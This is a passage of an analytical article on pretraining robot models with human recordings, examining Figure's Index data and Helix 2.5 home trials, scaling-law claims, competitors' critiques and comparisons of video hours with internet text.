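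The company explains this by looking at the model's internal representations. Without earlier robot training, the model represented people and robots quite separately, but with varied robot training the representations overlapped. A model that has controlled several different arms has presumably had to learn what a movement has in common across all of them, and can then handle a human arm as another example. Overlap and performance rose together, but that doesn't prove the overlap caused the improvement.

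Human recordings may also become more useful on their own when there are enough of them. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) trained a VLA on over 20,000 hours of first-person video with labelled movements, and describes transfer to robot hands as fundamentally a matter of scale. However, all of these models started from a vision-language model, so they had already learned from internet text before they were trained on human recordings.

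### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, which dropped the language model, collects human behaviour through Index, an app that pays people to film themselves at work. Figure's *Introducing Index* says the company paid them $15 million in the first four months, a little under a dollar for each of their 16 million videos. Every 1,000 hours contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. Software filters the uploads, removes near duplicates and rebalances the rest so that common tasks don't dominate, and human analysts look for fraud.

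In September 2026, Figure released Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robot. Figure pretrained it from random weights, entirely on Index. The company then rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds there. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), said the robots worked "without any new training".

That phrase applies only to the homes. Figure had trained the model on each of the three chores with data from other places, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), an account on the Korean PyTorch forum. Figure used a separate version of the model for each chore and kept each version unchanged in all 30 homes. An AI model and then people checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data for the chores. The robots used the sofas, beds and work surfaces already in the homes.

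So the robots were doing familiar tasks in new places with new objects. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, wrongly says the robots had never seen these tasks.

A robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if someone had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Before every trial, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the bed in no fixed pattern. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was blind.

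For comparison, Figure trained a second model on the same chores, with the same design and settings, but without pretraining on Index.

| Chore | Required for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
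| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the model without Index, but the counts come to 8.3%, as 박정환 noticed.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the difference look larger than it would for single objects. If a robot puts each of 14 toys away with probability q, and the toys don't affect one another, it clears the room with probability q^14. A success rate of 5% then corresponds to

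q = 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.81

and a success rate of 40% to q ≈ 0.94. Pretraining would have reduced the failures per toy from about 19% to 6%. That is a big improvement, but a less startling one than an eightfold increase. By the same reasoning, clearing the room 95% of the time would require a failure rate of about 0.4% per toy.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that none of the test tasks made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. Figure takes this as a sign that the model learned something general about behaviour instead of rehearsing the three chores. But 1.9% could still be a lot of practice, because people now upload about 50,000 hours a day, and that share of one day's uploads would be about 950 hours of one chore. A better test would be to remove every recording of bed-making from Index and measure how much of the gain remained.

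### What Figure compared it with

The model without Index was trained on the chores from scratch. Almost any sensible pretraining would have helped it, including pretraining on text and images. The experiment therefore shows how much Index helps compared with no pretraining, but not whether Index is a better starting point than a language model. To test that, Figure would have to train a third model on the same chores, starting from a vision-language model, and preferably a fourth with both kinds of pretraining.

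Helix 02, the previous version, did start from a vision-language model. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a version of Helix 02 trained for the same task, and 腾讯科技 reports that Helix 2.5 achieved similar success with half as much data for the task. Helix 02 also had the advantage of being tested in the place its data came from, while Helix 2.5 worked in homes it had no data from. The result is encouraging for Index, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute it to the change of starting point.

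Index also relies on language. Figure generates several levels of written captions for every recording, and the people who make the recordings choose from a list of named tasks. Someone had already divided the day into episodes based on categories such as "folding laundry" and "stocking shelves". Helix 2.5 is therefore good evidence that a robot model can do without a ready-made language model, but weaker evidence that robots can do without the categories that come with language.

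Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* suggests that some skills require less information in the training data than others. Its robot learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone, although it too followed spoken or written requests. Video doesn't record finger forces, but a robot hardly needs that information to walk around a table.

### A scaling law with four points

Figure also claims to have measured the first scaling law for transfer from people to humanoids. It pretrained four models of the same size on nested subsets of Index, with each subset twice as large as the one before. It then trained all four on the same robot data and measured how well they predicted the robot's next movement. The error fell with each doubling of the pretraining data. Figure used the first three results to predict the fourth model's error before training that model, and was off by 0.54% of the total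 improvement.

A common scaling law is a simpler version of the one fitted to RoboJEPA, with the amount of data, D, in place of computation:

L(D) = E + A · D^(−β)

with E, A and β as fitted constants. Under this law, each doubling reduces the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous reduction. Suppose the first three losses were 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82 (invented numbers). The reductions are 0.10 and 0.08, so the next should be 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, for a loss of 0.756. An error of 0.54% of the total improvement would then be about 0.001.

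That is an impressive prediction, but three points are just enough to fix the three constants, and only one other point has tested the fitted curve. Eightfold is also a short range. In the invented example, the loss could never fall below 0.50, however much data Figure collected, but a slightly different curve through the same points could have a very different minimum.

The law also describes how well a model predicts movements, but customers care about whether the robot completes chores such as making a bed. A model can get better at predicting recorded movements while the robot keeps knocking the same pillow off the bed. Figure has reported chore success with and without Index, but a curve of chore success against the amount of data would be much better evidence of whether the success rate will rise from 56% to 90%. As 腾讯科技 points out, all four models were the same size, so the experiment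 also doesn't show how larger models would perform.

Figure is spending as though the scaling curve will hold. Its agreement with the computing company Nscale includes an initial commitment of $3.5 billion, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

### Competitors' objections

极客公园 also collected unusually blunt reactions from other robot makers. Tony Zhao, co-founder of Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failed trials. A robot that fails 44% of the time can't work alone in a home with children, pets and glassware.

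Zhao's company, Sunday, competes with Figure. Its model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 items of clothing (99.1%), but each trial involved one item, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them in a basket. At 99.1% per item, a robot would get through four about 96% of the time. Figure's model, Helix 2.5, succeeded on 62% of sets of four, which corresponds to about 89% per towel. Sunday's rate is still far better, though the two companies tested under different conditions. Figure's robot is also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the four towels in Figure's video took more than five minutes.

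Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, went further, arguing from Figure's numbers that imitation learning doesn't generalise. He counts a system as generalising only if it works in a new place and works every time.

This definition combines reliability with generalisation, which depends on the difference in success between familiar and unfamiliar places. A robot that made 56% of beds both in its own laboratory and in strangers' homes would be unreliable, but its success rate would not have dropped in the new places. Helix 02 succeeded about as often in a place it had trained in as Helix 2.5 did in unfamiliar homes, which suggests that many of Helix 2.5's failures came from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliar homes. The comparison would be cleaner if Figure had also tested Helix 2.5 in the places where it collected the data for the chores.

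Ensslen has a stronger argument if he means that imitation won't teach a robot what to do when something goes wrong. Helix 2.5 recovers from some mistakes. 智东西 describes it missing a toy and trying again from another angle, and it sometimes steps back or walks round the bed to reach the other side. People do these things too, so it may have learned them from Index. 极客公园 adds that expectations have changed since GPT-6, which can try an unfamiliar physical task, look at the result and revise its approach. A model that only continues learned movements may repeat the one that failed. The reporter thought the 30 homes still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms, so darker and messier homes might reveal more of these failures.

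### Half a million hours with artificial pincers

Generalist, another robotics company, records people doing manual work while wearing pincers called "data hands". The pincers record small movements as well as video, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a news report on the company's second model. A pincer resembles a robot's gripper, so the recordings should also show how far the hand is open, which Kareer and colleagues had to leave out of their data. However, Kareer and colleagues say that people find it hard to work naturally in such devices.

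Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* argues that robotics has relied on vision-language models for years without finding out whether robot training itself improves predictably with more data and computation. The company says its first model, GEN-0, improved this way. It told The Robot Report that every zero-shot task it tracked got better at the same time.

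GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Generalist trained it from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that it succeeded 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous model, and worked up to three times as fast. It needed about an hour of data from the robot itself for each task. The company concedes that GEN-1 doesn't solve all tasks, and that some would need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

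GEN-1 was very reliable at tasks it had an hour of robot practice for. Figure's Helix 2.5 worked in places it had never been, but fairly unreliably. Neither company has reported a test in which its robots were very reliable in unfamiliar places.

The successor, GEN-1.5, is more relevant to general inference. Generalist says the model can learn a new task in context from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, and that this ability comes from pretraining on physical experience. If so, in-context learning has appeared in a robot model that did not begin as a language model. But as with the string-reversal examples, a short demonstration may only help the model select a skill it already has. The training data may also have included written instructions, since "from scratch" means only that the model did not start from an existing language model.

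### Variety and repetition

新京报 (2026), in *机器人开始向更多人类买数据*, remarks that picking up a cup 10,000 times in one room is not the same as picking one up in each of 10,000 kitchens, shops and warehouses. A little statistics shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model has to estimate some average property of the task, such as how high a cup usually stands. Places differ from one another with variance s², and repetitions within a place differ with variance r². With n repetitions in each of m places, the variance of the estimate is

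s²/m + r²/(mn)

Let s² be 4 and r² be 1, and keep the total at 10,000 recordings.

| Places | Repetitions in each | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.0001 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0401 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0005 |

More repetitions reduce only the second term. A model trained in a single room can learn the height of its worktop perfectly and still be wrong about the next one. A robot has to learn much more than an average, but the same thing happens with light, handles and fabrics. DreamZero also did better with varied recordings than with the same number of hours of repetitive ones.

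Yao Maoqing, who runs the Chinese data supplier 觅蜂科技, told 新京报 that there are now too many recordings of people folding clothes, and that customers want recordings of plumbing, car repair, haircuts and manicures. He also said that most of the industry was talking about 10,000 hours of data in the first half of 2025, and that some customers now ask for ten million hours.

Even Index is less varied than it sounds. Its thousand hours cover 116 places, or one new place every 8.6 hours on average. In that time, someone reading 270 tokens a minute would read about 140,000 tokens, the length of a fairly long novel, which might describe dozens of places. A film of a kitchen contains far more detail than a novel's description of one, but the novel covers many more situations.

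### How many hours would match the internet?

LeCun puts all public text at about 30 trillion tokens. At 270 tokens a minute, which is roughly 200 words, reading it would take

30 × 10^12 / 270 ≈ 1.1 × 10^11 minutes ≈ 1.9 billion hours

Koetsier reports that people now upload about 35 minutes of recordings to Index every second. Over a day, that makes

35 × 86,400 ≈ 3 million minutes ≈ 50,000 hours

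At this rate, Index would need about 100 years to match the reading time of all public text, and about 120 years to match that of a 36-trillion-token corpus. The real figures are higher because the filters discard some of what people upload.

Figure says it is on a path to collecting 100 times as much, which would cut the time needed from a century to a year. But its current rate of 35 minutes of video per second means that an average of 2,100 people are recording at any moment. Collecting 100 times as much would take 210,000 people recording at once, or about 630,000 in total if each recorded for eight hours a day. A workforce that large is possible, and using cameras worn by people already at work would make it cheaper.

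Measured in bytes, the answer is completely different. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. If an hour of Index contains as much as an hour of seeing, one day's uploads contain

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 3.6 × 10^14 bytes

All public text is about 10^14 bytes, so Index would match it in bytes in under seven hours. Estimates based on bytes and on reading time differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and neither measures how much a robot could learn.

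Hours also don't measure what the recordings contain. An hour in which someone folds 50 similar towels may teach a model little more than the first ten minutes did. Writing is denser partly because a reader can take in within an hour what took the writer a week. An hour of first-person video, an hour recorded with data hands and an hour of precise motion capture also contain different information. eWeek's *Noitom Releases 617-Hour HiPHI Motion Dataset for Humanoid AI Research* quotes the head of Noitom Robotics, who argues that physical AI lacks data that machines can learn from, rather than data in general. He has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells precise recordings, but three hours of film from the right kitchen did raise π0.5's success with the spice rack from 32% to 71%.

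Measuring data by its effect would be more informative. Researchers could pretrain the same model on equal amounts of each kind of data, give each version the same practice at the same chores, and count how many beds it makes in homes that none of the data came from. They might find that an hour of hand data helps a robot fold towels as much as ten hours of ordinary video does, but barely helps it find the bedroom.
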